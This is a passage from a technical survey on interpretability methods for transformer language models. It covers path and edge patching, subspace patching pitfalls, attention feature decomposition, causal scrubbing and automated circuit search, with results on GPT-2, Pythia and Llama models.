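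The method scores each edge at each position and adds edges that cross positions. A head that writes at END has separate key and value edges from each position it can attend to, and a query edge at END. The method can so distinguish a head that copies from "Mary" from one that copies from "John", even though both use the same value matrix.

Position-specific scores are hard to average when sentences have different lengths. Haklay and colleagues handle this with a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans that every example shares. For example, "War" and "Black Plague" both fill the subject span, so their edges can be compared even though one has more tokens. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write and apply the schemas, and improved the results by giving it the tokens that most affected the studied model's prediction.

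They tested the method on GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, using indirect-object, greater-than, and gender-bias tasks. Circuits that distinguish token positions matched the full model's predictions with far fewer edges than circuits that don't, and with orders of magnitude fewer on greater-than. Schemas written by the language model did about as well as human ones when the model was given information about which tokens mattered.

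The method requires every example to contain the same spans in the same order, which rules out much ordinary text. Effects can still cancel within a span, because the method adds up the signed scores of its tokens. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that keeping positions separate doesn't always change the conclusion. In five models, it compared the scores of edges shared by circuits from different kinds of input. The scores were about equally similar whether or not it kept positions separate, with cosine similarities between roughly 0.95 and 0.99.

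Patching a single position can also hide an effect. Edin and colleagues describe a head that divides its attention equally between two positions with the same value. Blocking its attention to one position moves the weight to the other and leaves the output unchanged, so the head's effect appears only when both are blocked. They found cases close to this on every input they tested, between 65 and 1,200 per input on average. If a key edge seems to do nothing at one position, it is worth also patching it together with other positions that hold similar information.

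A graph can also keep the positions and merge the layers. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) did this for prompts in which Gemma-2 2B learns a task from worked examples. Its edges run between parts of the prompt, such as from an example's input to that example's output. This graph shows where information travels in the text but not which layers or heads carry it.

### How newer architectures change the graph

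For grouped-query attention, Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, writes head $i$ as

$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)V_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor},$$

where $r$ is the number of heads that share one set of keys and values. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 heads per layer but only two sets of keys and values, so a layer has 16 attention inputs instead of 36. Over its 28 layers, this leaves 72,576 edges between heads instead of 163,296.

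Patching an edge into a shared key changes where six heads attend, so the experimenter can't tell from the result which of them produced the effect. The split inputs in TransformerLens are shared in the same way, so to test how one head uses the keys, the experimenter has to first duplicate the keys for each head and then patch only one copy. Each head still has its own queries, so query edges mean the same as in GPT-2.

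Venkatesh reports that one knockout removed at least 80% of the logit difference on the indirect-object task in three Qwen2.5 models, while three Pythia models, whose heads don't share keys and values, needed two to five. He concludes that sharing keys and values concentrates circuits. But the two families also differ in training data and methods, as he acknowledges, and knocking out a shared set of keys and values disrupts six or seven heads at once. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head was in the first layer, while the control heads came from the middle layers, so the control doesn't rule out that damage to the first layer harms the model in general.

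*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a benchmark for circuit searches that covers GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. All but GPT-2 use grouped-query attention, so readers can compare edge counts from these models only if they know how a method treats the shared inputs.

Pythia models run attention and the MLP in parallel on the same residual stream, so a head has no edge to the MLP in its own layer, unlike in GPT-2. A head in the last layer therefore has only one outgoing edge, to the final residual stream. Rushing and Nanda used this to isolate layer normalisation, since nothing else can respond when such a head is ablated. Code written for GPT-2 that includes the edge from a head to the MLP in its own layer would measure a connection that doesn't exist in Pythia.

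Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 normalise the output of an attention layer before adding it to the residual stream. The heads in a layer therefore share an output scale, and changing one head rescales the other heads' contributions. Subtracting a head's raw output from the stream gives the wrong answer in these models. The experimenter must either renormalise the layer's whole output with the one head replaced, or freeze the output scale and treat each head's share as a separate term. Code written for GPT-2 therefore needs checking before it is reused on these models.

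Models that process images can also differ in which positions are connected. In Gemma 3, image tokens attend to one another in both directions, so *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended a circuit-tracing library to allow for this. Wang and colleagues could argue that the key at "Mary" contains nothing about a later repetition of "John", but that reasoning fails between two parts of an image because the earlier part can contain information about the later one.

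The table lists the main choices.

| Choice | Question it answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute MLP layers | How much does A affect B without help from another head? | Crediting A with work that MLP layers do |
| Make each MLP layer a node | How much does B use of what A itself writes? | Missing a head that acts through an MLP layer left out of the search |
| Recompute the normalisation scale | What would the model do if this signal changed? | Mixing the signal's effect with the rescaling of all the others |
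| Freeze the normalisation scale | How much does this signal add to the receiver's input? | Leaving out rescaling that happens in the real model |
| Patch every position | What is the edge's overall effect on the prediction? | Opposite effects cancelling |
| Patch one position | Where in the text does the edge matter? | Missing an effect that another position can replace |
| Patch a shared key or value | Does this group of heads depend on A? | Attributing the group's effect to one head |

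## Finding out what information an edge carries

If patching head 8.6 into the query of head 9.9 lowers the logit difference, the edge between them carries information that helps the model choose "Mary". That information could be the name "John", the position where "John" first appears, or something harder to describe. To find out, researchers have changed one kind of information at a time in the counterfactual prompt, patched only a small part of the signal, or split the signal into learned features.

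### Changing one kind of information at a time

The counterfactual prompt about Alice, Tom and Kate removes all the task information at once. Wang and colleagues used more selective counterfactuals to study the four S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the subject. They suspected that these heads send both a token signal, which identifies the repeated name, and a position signal, which identifies where that name first occurred. For the sentence about Mary and John, counterfactuals like these change the two signals separately:

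- "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" keeps the position signal but makes the token signal irrelevant.
- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps the token signal and inverts the position signal.
- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" inverts both.

Combining these changes gave six datasets. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all four heads with their outputs on each dataset in turn, and measured the logit difference for the original names:

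| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

They approximated the results with

$$\mathrm{LD}\approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}}+0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

where each $S$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for a random name. The position signal therefore matters more than twice as much as the token signal. The formula's average error is 7% of the original logit difference, and all six measured values are higher than it predicts. Adding a constant of 0.28 would reduce the error to about 3%, so the two signals barely interact, and a small part of the preference for "Mary" seems to come from elsewhere.

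Wang and colleagues patched whole head outputs rather than the edges into the name movers' queries, so that the name movers could still affect one another. The drawback is that their results include effects through every route out of the four heads. The attention patterns suggest that the queries are the main route, since the name movers attended to the first "John" when both signals were inverted. A stricter test would use single-edge patching into each name mover's query, which would still let the name movers affect one another.

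Wang and colleagues also traced the position signal back one step. Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads from sentences with an altered position signal caused at least 88% of the drop seen for the S-inhibition heads. Patching them from sentences with different names in the same positions caused less than 8%. The token signal must therefore come from somewhere else, perhaps directly from S2, where the S-inhibition heads attend and the residual stream contains the name.

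It is less certain what "position" means here. Using sentences with longer openings barely changed the logit difference (3.57 against 3.56), so the signal doesn't seem to depend on absolute position. But swapping the first two names changes both their order and the distance between the two mentions of "John". The signal could mean "avoid the first name" or "avoid the name this many tokens back", and these six datasets don't distinguish between the two. Selective counterfactuals can separate kinds of information only if the experimenter varies them independently.

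### Patching only what the receiver reads

A different approach starts from the weights. Before the softmax, a head's attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is proportional to $x_i^\top\Omega\,x_j$, where $\Omega=W_Q^\top W_K$ is called the QK matrix. In GPT-2 small this matrix has 768 rows and columns but a rank of at most 64. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break up a matrix, writes it as

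$$\Omega=\sum_{k=1}^{64}\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top .$$

Each term projects the residual stream at the query position onto the direction $u_k$ and the residual stream at the key position onto the direction $v_k$, then multiplies the results. An earlier component can therefore influence the head's attention only by writing along directions in these 64 pairs.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, applied the same decomposition to the senders in GPT-2 small. A sender's value and output matrices combine into an OV matrix, which determines what the head writes for each position it attends to. This matrix also splits into 64 parts, each of which writes along a single direction. To measure how strongly two matrices are connected, they used a composition score from Elhage and colleagues,

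$$\mathrm{CS}(W_1,W_2)=\frac{\lVert W_1W_2\rVert_F}{\lVert W_1\rVert_F\,\lVert W_2\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With whole heads the score was mostly noise, and pairs of heads known to interact scored no higher than random ones. Splitting the sender made the connection visible. One of the 64 parts of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for its connection to head 9.9.

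To test whether these parts matter, Merullo and colleagues deleted them from the weights one at a time. They measured inhibition as head 9.9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the best-connected part of a single S-inhibition head generally reduced inhibition by 7–14%, although the deletion in head 7.3 had little effect. Keeping only the best-connected part of each head left an inhibition score of 0.3, compared with 0.7 in the intact model. Keeping the part with the largest singular value instead left a score of 0.04. The direction a head writes to most strongly therefore need not be the one its receiver uses.

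They then replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the direction that its best-connected part writes to. A large multiple with one sign shifted head 9.9's attention away from the first name, and one with the opposite sign shifted it away from the second. The inserted vector came from the weights, so it contained no information about the names in the sentence. This is good evidence that the direction carries the position signal, and it suggests that the signal encodes whether a name comes first or second rather than a distance in tokens.

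Some edges don't carry their information in a single direction. The duplicate-token head 3.0 needs two directions to send information to the S-inhibition heads' values, and Merullo and colleagues found no dominant channel from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads.

### When a subspace patch misleads

Patching a subspace means replacing the signal along a few directions and leaving the rest unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can produce the expected result through a route the model doesn't normally use.

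In their toy network, an input $x$ produces the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second value plus the third. The output always equals $x$, and only the third value carries the signal, because the output ignores the first value and the second is always zero. Suppose the input is 1, and we patch from an input of 3 along the direction that combines the first two values equally. The hidden values change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(2,1,1)$ and the output becomes 3, just as if we had patched the third value. Along this direction, the two inputs differ only in the first value, which doesn't affect the output, but the patch also changes the second value, which does.

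Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small when they searched for directions that carry the position signal. Patching one direction inside MLP layer 8 reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, although patching the layer's entire hidden activation raised it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. In a similar test, the effect of a residual stream direction, chosen because it most changes the name movers' attention, fell only from 111.5% to 106.5%. Researchers can test any patched subspace this way, by removing the part that the receiver's weights map to zero and checking whether the effect remains.

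Merullo and colleagues addressed the worry by patching the directions they had found between closely matched sentences. This reduced the logit difference by 97.5% and made the model choose the wrong name in 35% of cases. Their baseline of −8% is weak because it is the result for the whole of MLP layer 8, which contributes little to the task. A better comparison is the table above, where inverting only the position signal in the four heads' full outputs reduced the logit difference by about 128%. The two experiments used different sentences, but the comparison suggests that a few directions carry most of the position signal.

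### Finding the signal behind an attention pattern

*Talking Heads* began with pairs of heads already known to interact. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) searches for the senders and the subspace together. For a head that attends from one token to another, it looks for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended there if those components hadn't written to that subspace.

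The softmax makes this difficult because every attention weight depends on all the scores. In their poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella replace the weight with a linear quantity called relative attention. It is the score for the chosen token minus the average score for the others:

$$c_{ij}=A'_{ij}-\frac{1}{i-1}\sum_{m\le i,\;m\ne j}A'_{im},$$

where $A'$ is the score before the softmax. Since this is linear in the scores, it splits exactly into one term for each channel of the QK matrix. They keep the fewest channels whose terms add up to the total, then the fewest earlier components that account for what those channels receive. Repeating the search for each component found gives a circuit for a single prompt from one ordinary run of the model, with no counterfactual.

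The linear substitute let in many irrelevant components. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, corrected this by working with the actual attention weight. They treat each combination of an earlier component and a channel as a candidate signal, rank the candidates by a gradient-based estimate of their effect, and remove them in order until the weight falls below a threshold. On the indirect-object task, the average circuit became much smaller:

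| Model | Edges, 2025 method | Edges, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |

Most of the remaining signals use a single channel. The 2026 method also works on models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their position. *Talking Heads* could not calculate its query and key scores in such models, but Franco and colleagues apply the rotation to the stream vectors first, so they need only one QK matrix per head.

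A language model interpreted each signal by describing the texts in which the signal was strongest. A judge model then tested whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this measure, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is fairly lenient, because a vague description can pass if it does better than chance.

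The descriptions suggest that head 9.9 finds the right name differently depending on the order of the names. When the indirect object comes second, four heads mark it as the "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the last token. When the indirect object comes first, the signals mark looser kinds of parallel structure. Franco and colleagues also report that the signals reaching 9.9's query in the two cases have a negative cosine similarity. The difference in upstream heads is stronger evidence of two mechanisms than the negative similarity, which doesn't establish them alone because the position signal in *Talking Heads* also points in opposite directions for the first and second name.

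Unlike path patching, this tracing method also removes information that the original and counterfactual prompts share, such as the fact that a token is a name. Its traces can therefore include signals unrelated to the choice between "Mary" and "John". The method also explains only where heads attend, not what caused an MLP layer to write a signal.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, return to contrasting prompts. They compute the average product of queries and keys that match on some property, do the same for keys that don't match, and take the difference between the two averages. The singular vectors of this difference give the subspace for that property. They tested this on Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B with prompts that place nine objects in labelled boxes and ask where one of them is. In Llama, the order in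 which an object appeared usually took up two or three dimensions of a head's query-key space, and the object's identity took up nine or ten.

Lee and colleagues then swapped the keys of the correct box and another box within these subspaces. Swapping one subspace moved some of the attention to the wrong box, swapping both moved most of it, and swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. Part of the attention score remained unexplained. The experiment shows what information the head reads, but identifying the earlier components that wrote it would require edge patching.

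### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

A direction found from the weights may not correspond to a recognisable concept. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from features learned by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few active features. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

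The work fills a gap in Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs, which show how features in a language model influence one another and its output. The earlier method froze every attention pattern to make those influences linear, so a feature could change what a head copied but not where it attended. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph showed a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but not why the model had attended to "Sally" rather than another word. It also added up the contributions of all the heads, so it didn't show which ones carried the signal.

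If the stream at position $i$ is a sum of feature directions $d_a$ with strengths $f_a(i)$, plus a constant and an error, the attention score becomes

$$x_i^\top\Omega\,x_j=\sum_{a,b}f_a(i)\,f_b(j)\;d_a^\top\Omega\,d_b+\text{terms with the constant or error}.$$

Each term belongs to a pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side, and is zero if either is absent. A second calculation, called head loading, measures how much each head contributes to an edge between two features. It multiplies the strengths of the two features by the head's attention weight and by how strongly its OV matrix maps the first feature's direction onto the second's. To keep the number of routes manageable, Kamath and colleagues use features from every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer of heads.

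This breakdown of the score is exact once the features are given, but it doesn't establish that the model's answer depends on any particular pair. For some of their examples, Kamath and colleagues tested this by strengthening or weakening features where the chosen heads read them:

| Example | Suggested mechanism | Evidence beyond attribution |
|---|---|---|
| The second "Aunt" attends to "Sally" | Heads look for the name of an aunt or uncle | Removing that feature from the keys made the model predict generic aunt names |
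| "Sally" attends to the first "Aunt" | First names look for a preceding title | None |
| The opposite of "petit" in French | "Opposite" features activate heads that turn small into large | Suppressing them made the model predict synonyms of "small" |
| Multiple-choice question | Heads look for a "correct answer" feature | Steering moved this feature between the answer options |
| "The color of a banana is yellow?" | Some heads respond to a match, others to a mismatch | Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries changed "Yes" to "No" |
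| "18+5=23?" | The same heads check sums | Attention patterns only |

The interventions in the first example resemble edge patching because they change a feature only where certain heads' keys read it. Kamath and colleagues had to steer roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get the effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate. Steering can push a feature to a strength it would never have on real text, which is less likely when the replacement value comes from a counterfactual prompt.

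The explanation is still incomplete. In the multiple-choice example, the error terms obscured where the "correct answer" feature came from. The pairs also explain the score before the softmax rather than the attention weight. A pair that adds the same amount to every position's score doesn't change the attention weights, so one has to compare the chosen position with competing positions, which Kamath and colleagues still do by hand.

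*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) found a similar result on a related prompt about the opposite of "large", in a model retrained to have sparse attention. Five query-key pairs in late layers carried 80% of the attribution from features for "large" to the prediction "small". Features for brackets mainly drove the queries, and features for "opposite" and "large" drove the keys. The same analysis of the ordinary model gave a much more complicated circuit, so the short explanation may depend partly on the retraining.

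## Testing whole paths from input to output

The experiments so far change one signal, or a small group of signals, and measure the effect on the prediction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead start with a list of the paths thought to carry the behaviour, then give every other path the counterfactual input at the same time. If the list is right, the output should hardly change.

Testing whole paths tests an explanation as a whole. A circuit traced stage by stage can consist entirely of edges with large effects and still leave out something the model needs. When whole paths are tested, a missing path usually changes the output. But the hypothesis concerns only where information travels, so someone can list the path from the second "John" through head 3.0 to a steering head without knowing what 3.0 computes.

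### Giving each path its own input

To patch some paths but not others, the experimenter has to send two different inputs through the same component. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do this with an operation called "treeify". When a component's output goes to more than one destination, they give each destination its own copy of that component and everything upstream of it. They repeat this until every output has a single destination. The result is a tree with the model's output at the root, a copy of the input at each leaf, and exactly one path from each leaf to the root. In the earlier two-component network, this gave each of the four paths its own copy of the input.

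The tree computes the same output as the model, $G(x)$, when the original prompt $x$ is at every leaf. To test a set $P$ of important paths, the experimenter puts $x$ at the leaves of those paths and the counterfactual prompt $x'$ at all the other leaves. The tree's output is then $G_P(x,x')$.

In practice, there is no need to build the whole tree. If all the paths into a head are unimportant, the head has the same output as in an ordinary run on the counterfactual prompt, so one stored output can be reused for every copy. Stored outputs from a run on the original prompt can likewise be reused for heads that receive only that prompt. Only components that receive a mixture of the two prompts need to be recomputed.

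This shortcut works because all the unimportant paths share one counterfactual prompt. Drawing a new prompt for each path would also make the result depend on how finely the researcher divides the model. Suppose an attention layer is unimportant, and its 12 heads are redrawn as separate nodes. With one shared counterfactual prompt, the 12 replaced outputs still add up to the layer's output on that prompt. If each head had its own prompt, the hypothesis could fail even though the model and the claim are the same as before.

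### Scoring a hypothesis

Few hypotheses about a real network hold exactly, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure how far the output moves. Let $\delta$ be some measure of the difference between two outputs, such as the absolute difference between two numbers, or the KL divergence between two probability distributions. The average unexplained effect is

$$\mathrm{AUE}(P)=\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\big[\delta\big(G(x),\,G_P(x,x')\big)\big].$$

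To put this on a scale, they compare it with the average total effect, which is the change when every path receives the counterfactual prompt:

$$\mathrm{ATE}=\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\big[\delta\big(G(x),\,G(x')\big)\big],\qquad \text{proportion explained}=1-\frac{\mathrm{AUE}(P)}{\mathrm{ATE}}.$$

In the two-component network, leaving out only the path through both components gives an unexplained effect of 8 out of 12, so the remaining three paths explain 33%. A hypothesis that includes every path always scores 100%, so a score means little without the number of paths included. A hypothesis that includes no paths scores 0%, and a bad one can score below zero because mixing two prompts can disturb the output more than switching completely to the other prompt.

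The choice of $\delta$ determines which effects a hypothesis must explain. If $\delta$ compares the model's loss on the token that actually comes next, for example, paths that only move probability from one wrong token to another don't count. But when the model is nearly always right and very confident, switching the whole prompt produces an enormous loss, which makes the average total effect so large that even a poor hypothesis scores close to 100%. In that case, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest a smaller baseline, such as the loss from giving every possible answer the same probability.

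Another choice is whether to average before or after taking the absolute value. Suppose a researcher asks a model for the bigger of two animals in half the prompts and the smaller in the other half, and the model slightly favours whichever name is more common. This bias helps as often as it hurts, so its effects cancel when the researcher compares average losses, and the researcher can ignore the paths responsible for it. The average unexplained effect takes the absolute value for each pair of prompts before averaging, so those paths still affect the result.

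### How much the textbook account of induction explains

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the test to induction heads, which complete repeated sequences. For example, after "Newport Folk ... Newport", they raise the score for "Folk". The model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. Based on the attention patterns, head 0.0 appeared to be a previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 appeared to be induction heads.

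The data were the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web texts that the model had not seen in training, and the counterfactual was another text chosen at random. The measure was the absolute change in loss at each token. Paths that did not pass through the two induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6, always received the original text. A score of 0% therefore means that a hypothesis does no better than giving the counterfactual text to every path through those heads.

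In the textbook account, the induction head needs three pieces of information. Its value at "Folk" comes straight from the embedding of "Folk", and its query at the second "Newport" comes straight from the embedding of "Newport". Its key at "Folk" comes through the previous-token head, 0.0. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested these claims separately and together, then added paths in three rounds:

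| Paths counted as important | Values only | Queries only | Keys only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| Plus other first-layer heads reading the same token | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| Plus a longer stretch of context for queries and keys | | | | 55.2% |
| Plus paths for general repetition | | | | 73.5% |

The first addition was a set of paths through several first-layer heads that attend partly to the token at their own position. From that token, these heads write a fixed transformation of its embedding, which the induction heads could have learned to read along with the embedding itself. Adding these paths helped the values and queries a good deal. For the keys, the researchers let every first-layer head pass on the previous token but removed any token before it. The score barely rose, which suggested that the keys had been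 using those earlier tokens.

The second addition put them back. Some first-layer heads, particularly 0.6, attend to several recent tokens, so the model could match a sequence longer than a single word. The shortest window that worked well was three tokens. With queries and keys tested together, the score rose from 52.5% to 59.5%.

The third came from looking at individual tokens. For one text at a time, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues calculated

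$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[L(G_P(x,x'),y)-L(G(x),y)\big],$$

where $L$ is the loss and $y$ the actual next token. Without the absolute value, the result shows whether the missing paths had helped or hurt. In an article about the musician Jon Batiste, patching everything outside the hypothesis that ran through head 1.5 raised the loss on tokens like "Bat" and "Newport" when they had already appeared. It lowered the loss on "Jazz" in "Newport Jazz Festival", because the original model had expected a second "Folk".

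The pattern suggested that, besides induction, head 1.5 does something simpler that the researchers call parroting. The head attends to earlier tokens of a kind that tends to recur, such as names, and raises their scores as next-token predictions, whatever the current token is. This requires the head's keys to contain information about the token at their own position. Adding the paths from that token to the head's keys brought the score to 73.5%.

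They also tested parroting on narrower data. Before the last addition, the hypothesis left 24% of the effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps, but 54% on uncommon words that had already appeared. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the paper gives two different baselines for the full dataset, 0.702 and 0.432, and neither reproduces the 55.2% in the table. The difference between the two kinds of token is still large enough to support parroting.

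The textbook mechanism exists in this model, but it accounts for less than a third of what the two induction heads do on ordinary text. The heads' attention patterns look like textbook examples, so inspecting those patterns could not have shown this.

### Number ranges in GPT-2

The other experiment shows how the choice of counterfactual narrows the question. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 short prompts such as "The organization estimates that 35-", which it tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. The counterfactual prompt contained a different number. For each head in turn, they treated all the paths through it as unimportant and measured the KL divergence from the original prediction.

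They compared this with causal tracing, which adds random noise to the prompt's embeddings. Causal tracing seemed to implicate more heads, including 5.6 and 6.1. Feeding the noisy prompt into one of these two heads lowered the probability the model gives to numbers from 88.1% to 82.5% or 83.9%, depending on the head, while feeding in a prompt with a different number left it at about 88%. The researchers suspect that these heads detect that the token is a number, but not which number. Because every counterfactual prompt also contained a number, path patching did not detect this role and instead identified the heads that pass on the number's size.

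When heads were added to the hypothesis in order of their individual effects, heads 9.1 and 8.8 alone recovered 72.8%, and eight of the 144 heads recovered 98.0%. Head 9.1 is also part of the greater-than circuit that Hanna and colleagues traced.

### Adding claims about what components compute

Researchers usually believe more about a path than that it matters. For example, calling head 3.0 a duplicate-token head is a claim about what it computes. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test such claims. It came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation where Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also worked.

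In causal scrubbing, the researcher writes the hypothesis as a simple program and matches its steps to components of the network. Suppose the input is three numbers and, under the hypothesis, component A checks only whether the first is greater than 3. Then A's output on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its output on (8, 0, 4), because both inputs pass the check. Causal scrubbing makes every such swap that the hypothesis permits. It works back from the output. For each important component, it draws a random input that agrees with the original on the claimed property, then repeats this for whatever feeds into that component. Parts outside the hypothesis receive values from any random input. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

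Path patching is the special case of causal scrubbing in which the hypothesis makes no claims about what components compute. Important paths then keep exactly the original input, and the test needs only two inputs, while other causal scrubbing tests can need many more. On a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced, the test of the most detailed hypothesis combined up to 51 inputs in a single run. That hypothesis recovered 72% of the model's performance, compared with 88% and 84% for two less detailed versions. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, so it has more chances to fail. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) places both methods within a general theory in which a good explanation is a simpler causal model of the network.

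Redwood's researchers also applied causal scrubbing to induction in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. Their model had the same layout as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' model, and the same three heads played the same roles. The textbook account recovered 35% overall. Tested separately, its claims about the values recovered 90%, those about the keys 79% and those about the queries 51%. Allowing for three-token sequences and for first-layer heads that read the current token raised the total to 76%. Accounting for three first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token added another 10 points. Each copy has the same embedding, so these heads write nearly what they would if they attended only to the current token, and the researchers rewrote them that way.

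These percentages are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the causal scrubbing study used only tokens after which induction often helps. It also compared average losses, so improvements on some texts could offset damage on others. But both studies found that the textbook account was badly incomplete, and both improved it by including longer context and additional first-layer heads. The two studies came from the same organisation and probably used the same model, so their agreement is not independent replication.

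### What a high score leaves open

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues stress that their score measures whether the listed paths are sufficient, not whether the list is complete. Suppose a model's output is the majority vote of five identical components. Any three determine the output, so a hypothesis that lists only three leaves no effect unexplained. Swapping the two prompts doesn't reveal the missing two either, because the listed three also determine the output when they receive the counterfactual. The other two visibly affect the output only when the experimenter patches some, but not all, of the listed three. Real networks can behave similarly when several overlapping heuristics feed a function that saturates.

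*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) searched for attention routes in three 10-layer transformers and found a circuit that answered 93.40% of questions correctly on its own, compared with 99.83% for the full networks. The paper describes the circuit as sufficient but does not claim that it is unique or minimal. Of the 18 routes found in any of the three models, 17 appeared in all of them. This makes an accidental result unlikely, but a biased search could miss the same backup routes each time.

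A score can also be high because errors cancel. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) constructs a program that adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then wrongly adds 2, so its error is always 2. To test the false hypothesis that the last number doesn't matter, we replace it with the last number of another list. The error stays at 2 half the time, falls to 0 a quarter of the time, and rises to 4 a quarter of the time. The average is still 2, so a comparison of average losses gives the false hypothesis a perfect score.

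Taking the absolute difference for each example prevents this, and gives an average unexplained effect of 1. But the researcher then has to account for every quirk that moves the loss in either direction, including the bias towards common animal names. Even an average of absolute differences can hide a large error on a few rare inputs. When such errors matter, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest looking at the largest unexplained effect instead, although a finite sample may not contain the worst case.

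A good score on one dataset also doesn't show that the hypothesis holds on other data. Heads 5.6 and 6.1 look unimportant when every prompt contains a number, but they might matter if some prompts don't. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that if a hypothesis explains a behaviour during training but stops explaining it after deployment, the model may be producing the same outputs for a different reason, and someone should investigate. They did not test this idea.

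It is also unclear what score is good enough. In a comment on *Causal Scrubbing*, one of its developers regretted having been confident about how to interpret the percentages, and did not know whether scores of 20% or 50% meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right. Buck Shlegeris, a listed author who may have been the same commenter, later wrote that these results had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research, and that researchers should judge such methods by whether they help with practical tasks. Others disagreed in part, and one reply pointed out that the method had confirmed explanations of how small models do modular arithmetic. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues likewise did not show that a lower unexplained effect in path patching makes a hypothesis more useful for practical tasks, such as finding inputs that make the model fail.

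### Searching for paths instead of proposing them

All of this requires someone to propose the paths. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) automate that step with Isolating Path Effects (IPE), which scores one complete path at a time, from the embedding to the logits.

The method passes only the change in each signal along the path. Let $a$ be the component where the path starts, $f_1, f_2, \dots$ the components after it, and $r_k$ what $f_k$ reads on the original prompt. Then

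$$\Delta_0=a(x')-a(x),\qquad \Delta_k=f_k(r_k+\Delta_{k-1})-f_k(r_k).$$

Each component on the path reads its original input plus the change from the component before it, and passes on only the resulting change in its own output. The last $\Delta$ goes into the final residual stream, from which the model computes new logits. The calculation reruns only the components on the path. Everything else keeps its original value, so the result is the same as changing a single leaf of the tree. In the two-component network, the change along the longest path is −2 after $f_0$ and −8 after $f_1$, which matches the earlier result. Setting $\Delta_0=-a(x)$ instead removes the path's signal.

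There are far too many paths to score them all, so the search works backwards from the logits:

1. Score each component's direct edge to the logits, and keep those with an effect above a threshold.
2. Extend each surviving partial path by one component at the front, trying every earlier component that could feed it.
3. Score the longer paths and drop those below the threshold.
4. Set a path aside as complete when it reaches the embedding, and continue until no partial paths remain.

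Starting from the embedding would let the search reuse the changes it has already computed. But a path that stops halfway through the model has no effect on the logits by itself, and measuring all its possible downstream effects would take a full run of the model. Brunello and colleagues tried estimating these effects with gradients, but the estimates were poor in the early layers, where the choices in a forward search matter most.

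They compared the result with the indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, leaving out the negative name movers. With a threshold of 0.0001, the search recovered 97.5% of the circuit's nodes but only 47.6% of its edges. It recovered every node when they combined the results of two runs, one using removal and the other using counterfactual values.

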